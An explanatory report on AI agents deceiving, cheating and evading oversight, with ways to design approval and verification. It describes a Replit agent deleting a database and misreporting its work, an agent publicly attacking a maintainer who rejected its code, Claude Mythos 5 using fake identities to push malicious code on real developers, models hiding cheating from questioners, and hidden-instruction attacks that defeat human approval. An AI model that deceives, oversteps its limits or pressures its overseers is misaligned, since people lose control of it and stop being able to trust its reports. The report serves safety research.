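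Some of these rates probably overstate the problem. Guo and colleagues told the agent that the file contained everything it needed, and sometimes demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, which leaves little room to report a broken tool. They found that strict formats made concealment much more frequent. They kept the formats because real users impose them, which is a fair reason, but picking option B because the form accepts nothing else is different from forging a document. Their definition also covers an agent that misunderstands an error message and believes it succeeded. The forged documents are the strongest evidence because an agent is unlikely to create a fake file through a misunderstanding.

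Varying the incentives can also help distinguish concealment from confusion. *AI Deception* lists gaps in supervision and pressure from the surroundings among the conditions that trigger deception. *DecepEval* (2026) builds such conditions into its tests of whether agents invent tool results or conceal failures. In one test, an editor warns the agent that missing a deadline means failure and possible replacement. If adding only this warning makes false reports more common, confusion about the task is a poor explanation for the increase.

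Direct questions work less reliably than Maya's success suggests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. It defined cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models often failed to admit the cheating when questioned afterwards. According to the institute's report, quoted by CyberScoop, they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either. An overseer who relied on the agent's answers or reasoning would therefore have missed many cases.

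### What Gray Swan counts as cheating

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers newer models. Its reward-hacking test measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists three kinds of cheating: tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect.

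| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Much of this cheating need not deceive a person. In Faisal's example, someone asks an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deletes a 9,100 MB file that another team is still using and finishes without filing a report. The deletion crosses a boundary, but anyone could discover it by looking for the file. Only the missing report might mislead someone. Tampering with a scoring program is closer to deception because a person may later rely on the score, but the agent directly fools only the software. The headline figure of 4.1 per cent combines all three kinds, so it is not the rate at which Claude Fable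 5.2 lies to people.

An agent can also manipulate its user without cheating in this sense. Gray Swan has separate tests for this, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 per cent on sycophancy and 30.7 per cent on dark patterns. The dark-patterns score would be more useful to a company worried about express transfers.

The differences between neighbouring models are uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so it may cheat about as rarely as GPT-6.2 Sol or about as often as Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between these models and Grok 4.7 is much too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes them harder for developers to train on than a well-known blackmail scenario. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to the developers it ranks.

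These scores also count against the strong claim in *AI Deception* that deception grows with a model's abilities and that developers can't remove it without damaging the model's intelligence. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, and they cheat far less than weaker ones. This doesn't refute the claim, because cheating and deception aren't the same thing. But the two are closely related, and a developer evidently can reduce cheating without making the model stupid.

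### The dispute over what such tests show

Critics object that the test scenarios are contrived. The objection is strong against the sabotage scenario, because the researchers searched for a situation that would produce a striking failure. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating their frequencies as more than rough estimates. The objection is weaker against Guo and colleagues' tests, because broken tools and missing files are common in offices. But all of their tasks contained an obstacle, so their rates don't apply to ordinary work either. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in only about 2 per cent of 8,600 real coding sessions.

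A related complaint is that the model deceives because the researchers leave it no acceptable alternative. Gemini had already objected twice, and Maya had cut off the channel, but Gemini could still have refused openly or put a visible hold on the job. In eight of its 20 runs it did interfere openly, which is good evidence against the complaint in this case. In the file-reading tasks, the model could answer honestly in one sentence, at least where the format allowed one.

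Role-play is harder to dismiss as an explanation. A language model continues the text it receives, and the sabotage scenario gave Gemini a part to play. Its instructions described it as the team's unofficial technical lead, with two months on the project, and the message history included its own earlier protests. Gemini may have written what a wronged colleague in a thriller would do next. That possibility matters for explaining the behaviour and predicting when it will recur. It matters much less to the overseer, because real agents also read job descriptions and old messages, and a file of zeros ruins the run whether or not the agent was playing a character. Semafor's *Anthropic OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* also reports that a Claude Mythos model lied to real people, rather than fictional ones, in a UK AI Security Institute test.

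The model may also know that it is being tested. It might then behave better because it suspects that someone is watching, or misbehave because it thinks the test calls for it. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation, more than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the project in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to support either theory. Lynch and colleagues chose their main example from the runs in which Gemini voiced no suspicion, but they accept that a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

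Asking a model whether it is being tested doesn't reveal whether it would have suspected a test without the question. *I must delete the evidence* tested whether agents would help conceal fraud and violent crime, then repeated the test with an added request to state whether the scene was an evaluation or a deployment. GPT-5.2 answered "evaluation" seven times out of ten and said it was unsure the other three times. In the transcripts, models treated the request itself as a sign of a test.

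Researchers are now trying to make the tests harder to recognise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) separates suspicion caused by an unrealistic setting from suspicion caused by the task itself. To isolate the first, an auditing model recreates a harmless session from real use, and the model under test has to say which of the two is genuine. Other teams add the test to the end of a record of real work, or remove the personal details from real conversations and have a new model continue them. When continuing real conversations, models suspected a test about as often as they do in ordinary use. More realistic settings can't remove the suspicion that a task such as blackmail arouses by itself, so they will probably help most with tests of everyday false reporting.

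The main reply to all these objections is that nobody told the models to deceive in the sabotage scenario or the file-reading tasks, whereas the manipulation in the experiments with hidden aims began with an instruction. But a scenario can encourage deception without requesting it. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* describes a test in which researchers gave four models an impossible programming task and, in some versions, forbade cheating. The agents often cheated anyway, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest to avoid failure. Critics can still call the task artificial, but it is hard to argue that the agents thought they were doing what the researchers had asked.

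## What has happened in deployed systems

Microsoft (2026) found that companies have tried to make AI assistants promote them by hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. A reader who clicks such a button expects her assistant to summarise the page, but some of the buttons also pass the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant stores the instruction in its memory, it may favour the company weeks later, when the reader asks for advice and has forgotten the page.

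### Companies that plant recommendations

Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, and found free tools that help others use the technique. These companies neither built nor deployed the assistants, so they are outsiders hijacking someone else's agent, but their motive is commercial, like that of the payment company that earns a fee. They mislead users who mistake a recommendation for the assistant's own impartial answer.

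Security researchers discovered the case by examining the buttons. A user would have had little chance of noticing, since a planted recommendation looks like any other. To find the cause, she would have had to inspect the link or the assistant's memory.

Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many people clicked, how many assistants obeyed or whether anyone bought the wrong product. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, the assistants that sold so many sponsored books had explicit instructions from their operator to persuade. A single line in the assistant's memory describing a company as trustworthy probably has a weaker effect.

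### A maker's incentives

Deployers that steer their own users are harder to catch, because they write the instructions and usually keep the logs. In the best-documented case involving a model's maker, the company apparently didn't want the result. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

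OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its other evaluations and a trial with users looked good. ChatGPT was mainly answering questions, not acting through tools, but the mechanism is the same one that Williams and colleagues had produced with simulated users. OpenAI acknowledged risks to users' mental health, though nobody knows how many people took bad advice in the few days the update was live.

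### The Replit agent's false results

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies.

The agent deceived Lemkin through what it told him. The deletion itself was disobedient but not necessarily deceptive. By his account, the agent had earlier covered up faults in the program with invented data and false test results. After the deletion, it told him that he couldn't restore the database by rolling it back to an earlier state. He tried, and it worked. The lasting damage was therefore small, but a user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

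Lemkin made the case public by posting about it as it happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to keep test databases separate from live ones.

The two false reports probably have different explanations. The agent could have been guessing when it ruled out a rollback, if it had no reliable information about Replit's backups, which would make that statement an honest error. The invented data is harder to excuse, for the same reason as the forged documents in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and many news reports repeated the claim. The claim isn't good evidence, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce the sort of explanation a person would give.

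### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Maintainers decide which proposed changes enter a project, so they oversee any agent that submits code, even one run by a stranger. In February 2026, Shambaugh rejected a change from an agent named MJ Rathbun because the project wanted human contributors for that kind of work. The agent looked into his record and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and of protecting his own position.

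The agent pressured Shambaugh by attacking his reputation. He didn't reverse his decision to reject its code, and most people heard of the attack through a post he wrote about it. The agent later published an apology. The harm to him is difficult to measure, since a search for his name may turn up the accusation for years. He was well placed to defend himself, but another maintainer might have accepted the code to avoid the trouble.

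Outsiders can't tell how far a human directed the agent, MJ Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone run an agent at home. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reports that OpenClaw spawned more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours of its release in January 2026. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. But they had given the agent a written personality with strong opinions and a reluctance to back down. The operator has an obvious reason to play down their part, and the public can't check their account.

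If the operator told the truth, the agent manipulated a reviewer in pursuit of its task, with some encouragement from its instructions. If the operator ordered the post, a person used an agent to bully someone. Shambaugh would have faced the same accusations either way, but the difference matters for preventing future attacks. Better training might stop an agent that acts alone, but it would do less to stop an operator who can choose another model.

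### Mythos 5 and the project maintainer

The third case has much better logs. It began as a test but reached people who had nothing to do with it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave seven models a hacking challenge, which was to find a protected piece of data in a small simulated network. The institute had left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

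In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly told Mythos 5 that the intended route was off limits, which made an honest solution very difficult or impossible (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). After several permitted attempts failed, the model noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It picked a project that it thought the machine downloaded software from. The project belonged to developers with no connection to the test.

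Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises what Anthropic found in the transcript. Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account, proposed a change that contained malicious code, and emailed the maintainers as if it were a human user. An outside developer ran some of the model's other code in a sealed environment and warned the maintainers about it. Constantin quotes the model's objection, "I don't think your warning is fair." Mythos 5 then created a second identity and used it to vouch for the change by email and in the public discussion. UK AISI adds that the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It was still pressing the maintainers when it reached its token limit.

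UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the fake accounts as a way to pressure the maintainer. They were also deceptive, since two supposed users who agree look like independent support. The attempt failed when a maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, although it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

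The institute running the test found out through its general security monitoring, which on 28 July flagged data leaving through Tor, a service that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped the runs within about an hour. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, so the maintainer and the outside developer were checking Mythos 5 more closely than the institute was.

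Nobody had told the model to deceive, but its instructions didn't rule out social engineering either, because the institute had assumed a model with safety training wouldn't need telling. The faulty instructions explain part of the behaviour, but in some runs agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and had never before seen a model use this kind of social engineering on real people.

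### Whether the model knew its targets were real

Mythos 5 called the maintainers "personas" and often wrote that they were part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, it did not think it was attacking real people. To test whether it did believe this, both organisations replayed the run without real internet access and changed what the model had read or thought.

Timing mattered a great deal in Anthropic's replays, as reported in Bot Mutiny. When replayed from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time. That fell to 13 per cent when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's reasoning up to that point. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when the transcript made clear that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum"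 explains the difference.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, started their replays just before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far, and the researchers added to that summary up to sixteen pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all sixteen, it still attacked in every replay. The researchers then added an explicit order not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

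Constantin's article opens by stating that Mythos 5 kept attacking after it was told that its targets were real. That happened in these simulated replays. In July, the model had evidence that it was dealing with real people, but nobody had told it so explicitly.

Mythos 5 wasn't the only model with a gap between its answers and its actions. Of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, all but Claude Opus 5.5 often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would cause harm. The result depends partly on the question, because the gap was clear for just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. It still suggests that overseers can't reliably learn what an agent will do by asking what it thinks is right.

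The researchers favor motivated reasoning as the explanation, meaning that the model reaches whatever conclusion allows it to continue. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed fifteen types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation.

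This is decent evidence of bias, but it doesn't settle what the model intended. The researchers lack information about its training, and much of their evidence is the model's own words. The bias is a problem for overseers whether or not anyone intends it, because a monitoring program that reads an agent's reasoning may accept the agent's claim that a target is fake. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for that reason.

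To test whether the incident was a fluke, they put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason models gave in their reasoning for holding back.

| Model | Tried to deliver | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
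| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models never tried the attack, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it looked too difficult, so its score might rise in an easier setting. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs the model wrote that its tools were returning made-up results. Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 did so in 2 per cent of runs. The researchers can't tell whether the newer models have better values or are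 better at recognising tests.

### How incidents come to light

These manipulations became known largely because each failed at least partly. Lemkin noticed that his data was gone, Shambaugh found a blog post about himself, and UK AISI saw odd traffic. A user who believes a false report has no reason to complain. If the Replit agent had invented test results but deleted nothing, Lemkin might have launched his application and blamed its later faults on bad luck. Case reports therefore overrepresent clumsy attempts and victims who have an audience.

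Even an organisation with full logs can be slow to notice what its model has done. Bot Mutiny recounts another case, which Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. During a test, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police complained that it had taken two months to detect and report the tip. Nobody had tried to hide it, and Anthropic could have read the transcript containing it at any time.

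The cases also don't show how common the behaviour is. Nine of 43 runs is about 21 per cent, but all of those runs had open internet access and disabled filters, and faulty instructions sometimes made the task harder. UK AISI declines to estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have flagged the attack immediately. For Replit and OpenClaw, the number of comparable sessions that went well isn't public. Zhang's figure of about 2 per cent for severe misrepresentation of success in real coding sessions is more useful for estimating everyday risk because it has a denominator.

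### How well human approval holds up

Deliberate attacks can reveal failures that nobody would otherwise report. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, spent twelve months testing agents already in use. In June 2026, Microsoft reported that human approval was the safeguard its testers had defeated most consistently. An April 2025 version of Microsoft's list of agent failures had included this one on the basis of interviews, threat models and limited experience. The new finding comes from attacks on deployed agents, so it has firmer support than most entries in a threat catalogue.

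Microsoft describes the frequency as very high but doesn't publish a number or report how many systems the team attacked. Professional attackers with time to study a product will also succeed more often than most criminals. Some defeats didn't involve misleading anyone. In several engagements, an attack ran from beginning to end without any human involvement after the user had started the agent, so a more alert employee would have made no difference.

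Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users of the company's coding agent approved 93 per cent of its permission prompts. Many users also choose not to be asked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, found that new users let the same agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and that users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

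It is tempting to read 93 per cent as proof that people click without looking. But most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful, and a user approves 930. She could have refused all 20 harmful requests along with 50 harmless ones. She could equally have refused 70 harmless requests and approved every harmful one. In symbols, if *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, the approval rate is

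*A* = (1 − *b*)*a*<sub>safe</sub> + *b* *a*<sub>harmful</sub>,

where *a*<sub>safe</sub> and *a*<sub>harmful</sub> are the rates at which she approves each kind. When *b* is small, *A* depends almost entirely on the safe requests. A perfect reviewer in this example would approve 98 per cent, which is more than the real users did.

Users who approve an agent's actions automatically may still be supervising it carefully. In the February study, new users interrupted the agent in about 5 per cent of its turns (stretches of work between messages from the user), and experienced users in about 9 per cent. Experienced users seem to move from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That is reasonable for code that they can test and undo, but it would be a poor way to supervise the invoice payment, which may be irreversible by the time anyone objects.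 Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, so stepping in only when something goes wrong could work well for almost all actions and still fail on the few that matter most.

People also interrupt to add a detail or because they have changed their minds, so an interruption isn't necessarily a sign of vigilance. These figures also come from a coding agent whose users can often read what it produces. To find out whether its accounts employee is careful, the company would have to know which requests were bad. It could add a few harmless decoy requests with wrong account numbers to her normal work and count how many she refuses.

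## Levels of trust and tiers of verification

A company that can't be sure its accounts employee reads every approval prompt can still set limits in advance. It can give the agent a trust level, which sets how much the agent may do alone. It can also give each kind of action or claim a verification tier, which sets how thoroughly someone must check it, from no check to independent confirmation. Many schemes check trusted agents less. That makes sense if the worry is incompetence, but it is riskier if the worry is manipulation, because a single email can hijack an agent that has worked reliably for a year.

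### How much freedom an agent gets

*AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, a draft from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, defines three levels for a whole system. A Copilot is mainly an assistant whose actions are heavily constrained and require human oversight, and it has no permission to execute code. A Specialist has significant autonomy within a defined domain, can use powerful tools and may learn from interactions. A Prime Mover has broad autonomy and can orchestrate other systems, modify its own logic and interact with critical infrastructure.

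An assessor reaches a level by rating the system on three inputs:

- Execution power is constrained, capable or high leverage.
- Environment and adaptation, meaning how far outside events and other agents can change the system's behaviour, is isolated, connected or pervasive.
- Predictability and influence is verifiable, uncertain or opaque.

Of the 27 possible combinations, 4 make the system a Copilot, 16 a Specialist and 7 a Prime Mover.

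Predictability and influence is the input closest to manipulation, since CERT/CC defines it partly as the system's potential to "deceive or mislead users". But its three values describe only how well people can predict, trace and audit what the system does. An assistant that steered its users could therefore still count as verifiable if everything it said was logged. Changing the input from verifiable to opaque also raises the level by only one step in seven of the nine combinations of the other two inputs, and has no effect in the remaining two. The accounts assistant is plausibly capable and connected, which is one of those two combinations, so it would be a Specialist however opaque it was.

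A low trust level doesn't protect the user, because the levels mostly grade what an agent can do itself rather than what it can get someone else to do. In OWASP's invoice scenario, a copilot shows the wrong account number and a person makes the payment.

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) has agents earn their freedom and names its levels after job grades.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Minimum before promotion |
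|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Observe and report | Oversee it continuously | 2 weeks |
| Junior | Recommend, and act after approval | Approve every action | 4 weeks, with over 95% of recommendations accepted |
| Senior | Act within set limits and notify people | Read notices after the action | 8 weeks without a critical incident |
| Principal | Act on its own within a domain | Provide strategic oversight | Top level; a significant incident means demotion |

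Promotion also requires security checks, evidence of business value and sign-off by the people responsible. The 95 per cent threshold is the weak point because the framework measures accuracy by acceptance. In an invented example, a Junior assistant makes 100 recommendations, six of them wrong. If it reports its uncertainty and the employee rejects those six, it scores 94 per cent and stays a Junior. If it conceals its uncertainty and she accepts everything, it scores 100 per cent and can become a Senior, which acts first and tells her afterwards. The same incentive rewarded hidden errors in training.

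The Cloud Security Alliance describes a healthcare IT team whose agent passed the threshold for promotion, with people approving more than 95 per cent of its recommendations unmodified. The Alliance doesn't report how many of those approvals were correct. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93 per cent of its prompts with no promotion at stake, so 95 per cent may be only slightly higher than the rate at which people approve out of habit. The company would learn more by checking a random sample of accepted recommendations against outside records.

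The order of the security tests is also odd. The framework requires Senior agents to have passed a penetration test, but it requires adversarial testing only for Principals. An agent could therefore start acting without prior approval before anyone had seriously tried to trick it.

### Which actions need a check

OWASP recommends "dynamic intervention thresholds", which adjust the amount of human oversight according to risk, confidence and context. Low-risk decisions go through automatically, and people concentrate on high-risk anomalies. In the accounts department, a small payment to a regular supplier's usual account might need no approval, which would leave the employee more time to check unusual payments.

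An attacker may be able to influence some of these criteria. A hijacked assistant can report high confidence in a false account number. An attacker can also shift thresholds that adapt to past cases. In one of OWASP's examples, someone keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent expense claims to an agent, which flags them at first and later approves them as normal. Repeated submissions can't change a fixed rule, though a fixed rule copes less well with legitimate changes in the business.

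Microsoft suggests requiring stricter approval for actions that are harder to reverse or that could do more widespread damage (a larger "blast radius"). This is a better basis for approval because it depends on the action, not on how sure the agent sounds. Reading an invoice would need no approval, while an international transfer would need strict approval.

The company would still have to consider what each action makes possible. Changing a supplier's stored bank details affects one record and takes seconds to undo, but if the payment software uses that record without checking it, the edit determines where next month's money goes. The edit therefore belongs in the same tier as the payment. Microsoft's testers got past human approval partly through similar chains of actions, in which "no individual step clearly warranted review but the compound outcome did".

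The testers also exploited systems that requested approval only probabilistically, such as those in which a model decides whether to ask. Microsoft now recommends that requests be deterministic. For example, ordinary code would stop every payment to a new account for approval, regardless of what an email said.

### What each check establishes

Checks on agents can establish which agent is speaking, what it did, whether its claim is true, and whose interest it serves. Most technical work concerns identity and actions, which are easier to express mathematically.

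In *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, Hood (2026) proposes three tiers of identity for agents that deal with one another over the internet. A Tier 1 (Verified) agent has passed a cryptographic check at registration. A Tier 2 (Org-Asserted) agent has declared that it belongs to an organisation, without cryptographic proof. A Tier 3 (Experimental) agent is unregistered and must stay in development environments. The three routes to Tier 1 are dns-anchored, log-anchored and hybrid. On the dns-anchored route, the applicant proves control of the web domain it claims. The proposal is an individual's working draft, and parts of it are still placeholders.

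Tier 1 makes an agent eligible to carry out financial transactions. If the accounts assistant were in Tier 1, it would stay there after the forged email hijacked it, because the email changes what the assistant tells the employee but not its keys or domain. Hood covers behaviour separately, with a trust score from 0 to 1 that works like a credit rating, and leaves the formula to whoever issues the score. HUMAN Security's *About agent trust levels* makes a similar distinction, since the company may downgrade even a cryptographically verified agent for misconduct such as spamming or aggressive scraping. Scores like these can count only misconduct that somebody has noticed, and an employee who has paid the wrong account may not find out until the supplier complains.

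To establish what an agent did, a company can keep signed logs or use verifiable computation, which produces evidence that a program ran as claimed. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the options for agents on blockchains, the weakest of which provides no proof. With hardware attestation, a secure processor certifies which program ran. With fraud proofs, a result is accepted unless someone demonstrates an error within a set period. Cryptographic proofs let others check a computation without trusting whoever ran it.

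These methods have technical limits. Xia and colleagues note that a simple rule-based program can be formally verified against its specification, while a language model with 13 billion parameters can't be with current proof systems. Even an ideal proof of computation would show only that the model produced a given answer from a given input. If the input was a forged email, the proof would show that the company's assistant processed it correctly, but wouldn't reveal the forgery. Software that computes correctly can still lose money if its input is wrong. Xia and colleagues mention a loss of $1.78 million at Moonwell, a blockchain lending service, which resulted from a misconfigured oracle (a component that supplies outside data such as prices).

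The table compares two cases: the forged bank details, and the payment company that steers users towards express transfers for the fee.

| Question | Typical check | Forged bank details | Express transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent is speaking? | Signed identity | Nothing looks wrong | Nothing looks wrong |
| What did it do? | Signed log or proof of computation | An accurate record of a false assurance | An accurate record of a biased recommendation |
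| Is its claim true? | Comparison with an independent source | The false account comes to light | Nothing looks wrong, since express transfers are faster |
| Whose interest does it serve? | Review of its instructions and of the options it left out | The instruction turns out to come from the email | The fee comes to light |

A recommendation that looks sincere can pass the identity and computation checks no matter how bad it is. The express transfer also passes the truth check, so the company would need to compare the assistant's recommendation with the alternatives it could have recommended. This comparison is the hardest check to arrange when the payment company holds the instructions and logs.

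### What an independent check is worth

Suppose an attacker sends the accounts assistant many emails with hidden instructions. Let *p* be the share that hijack it, *m* the share of the resulting deceptions that the user misses, and *c* the share of those missed deceptions that an independent check catches. The share of attempts that end in harm is

*H* = *p* × *m* × (1 − *c*).

In HAT-Lab, participants who had seen only a disclaimer missed 91.4 per cent of attacks, which gives a value for *m*. The other two figures are assumptions for illustration: 10 per cent of the injections succeed, and the check catches 80 per cent of what users miss. Without the check, *H* is 0.10 × 0.914, or 9.1 per cent. With it, *H* falls to 0.0914 × 0.20, or 1.8 per cent.

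| Safeguard | Attempts that reach harm |
|---|---|
| Disclaimer only | 9.1% |
| HAT-Lab's interrupting alert, with 75% of attacks missed | 7.5% |
| Disclaimer and an independent check | 1.8% |
| The same, but half the checks rely on the agent's information | 5.5% |
| The same, but all the checks rely on the agent's information | 9.1% |

The calculation assumes that everyone who missed an attack was harmed and everyone who noticed one was safe, which HAT-Lab didn't establish. It still shows why a modest outside check can help more than a good warning. A warning has to make people suspicious of something that looks fine, but they can phone the supplier without suspecting anything.

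The last two rows show the effect when the check is no longer independent. Suppose a colleague of the employee must phone the supplier before any payment to a new account, and takes the number from the assistant's summary. The assistant copied that number from the forged email, so the attacker answers and confirms the details. The colleague has followed the procedure, but *c* is zero for this attack. The check works only if it relies on information that neither the attacker nor the agent could have altered, such as the phone number in a contract signed two years earlier.

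The 80 per cent also has to apply to the deceptions that got past the user. A check that mostly catches clumsy fakes, which she would have spotted anyway, adds much less than its overall success rate suggests.

An attacker can also keep trying. If each of 50 attempts had an independent 1.8 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 60 per cent, compared with 99 per cent without the check. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because the company would be more careful after catching the first forgery, provided that someone reported it.

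### Designing the request for approval

Microsoft and OWASP propose several ways to make approval harder to defeat. Microsoft makes its suggestions in response to its testers' findings but gives no figures for how well the suggestions work. To compare how much time the various methods take, suppose the employee handles 200 payments a week and spends 30 seconds on each prompt, or 100 minutes a week.

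One proposal is to build the prompt from the tool call, the structured command the agent sends to the payment software, and ignore the agent's description. This prevents what Microsoft calls "description laundering", in which an agent describes a risky action in harmless words. If the assistant wrote "confirm the usual payment" while sending money to a new account, the prompt would show the new account.

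In the invoice fraud, however, the tool call and the description may agree, since both contain the attacker's account number. The prompt would protect the employee only if the software also checked the number against her company's records and showed her that the company had never paid this account before. Raw commands also take longer to read than a friendly sentence. If a second model turns them into plain language, the company has to protect that model from hidden instructions too.

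Another proposal is to split compound actions into separate prompts. An assistant might ask for permission to "update the supplier and settle the invoice", which hides a change of bank details inside a routine payment. Splitting the request would expose the change. But if every payment needed three prompts, the employee would spend five hours a week on them instead of 100 minutes, and she would probably start approving them faster.

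Splitting can also hide the larger pattern. Each step in one of those escalating chains looks harmless by itself, so showing the steps separately doesn't reveal where they lead. According to Microsoft, detecting such chains requires analyzing the whole session, which most of the systems it tested did not do. A better prompt would list the parts and also state their combined result, for example that this supplier's future payments will go to a different bank.

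To reduce fatigue, OWASP recommends approving low-risk actions automatically, limiting how often agents may ask, and sharing the requests among reviewers. The few remaining interruptions can then be firmer. HAT-Lab offers some support for this, since its interrupting alert helped most where people had something easy to verify. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions were irreversible, which also suggests that a company could use its strictest stops only rarely. If 10 of the 200 payments needed attention, the employee could spend five minutes on each and still finish in half the time.

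The saving depends on sorting the payments correctly, because no person sees the other 190. A limit on requests can also be exploited. OWASP describes an attacker who uses hidden instructions to send reviewers thousands of trivial requests, so that they approve a fraudulent one without checking it carefully. With a limit in place, the same attacker could use up the day's allowance, so the software should hold any action that exceeds the limit rather than let it through by default.

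The fourth proposal is to confirm through a separate channel, which can mean two things. First, the payment software could send the request to the employee's phone, which the agent cannot reach. This would stop an agent that falsifies the prompt on her screen or presses the button itself. But her phone would show the same unfamiliar account number, so she would have no more reason to refuse. The second arrangement is to ask a separate source, such as the supplier. The 80 per cent in the calculation refers to this second arrangement.

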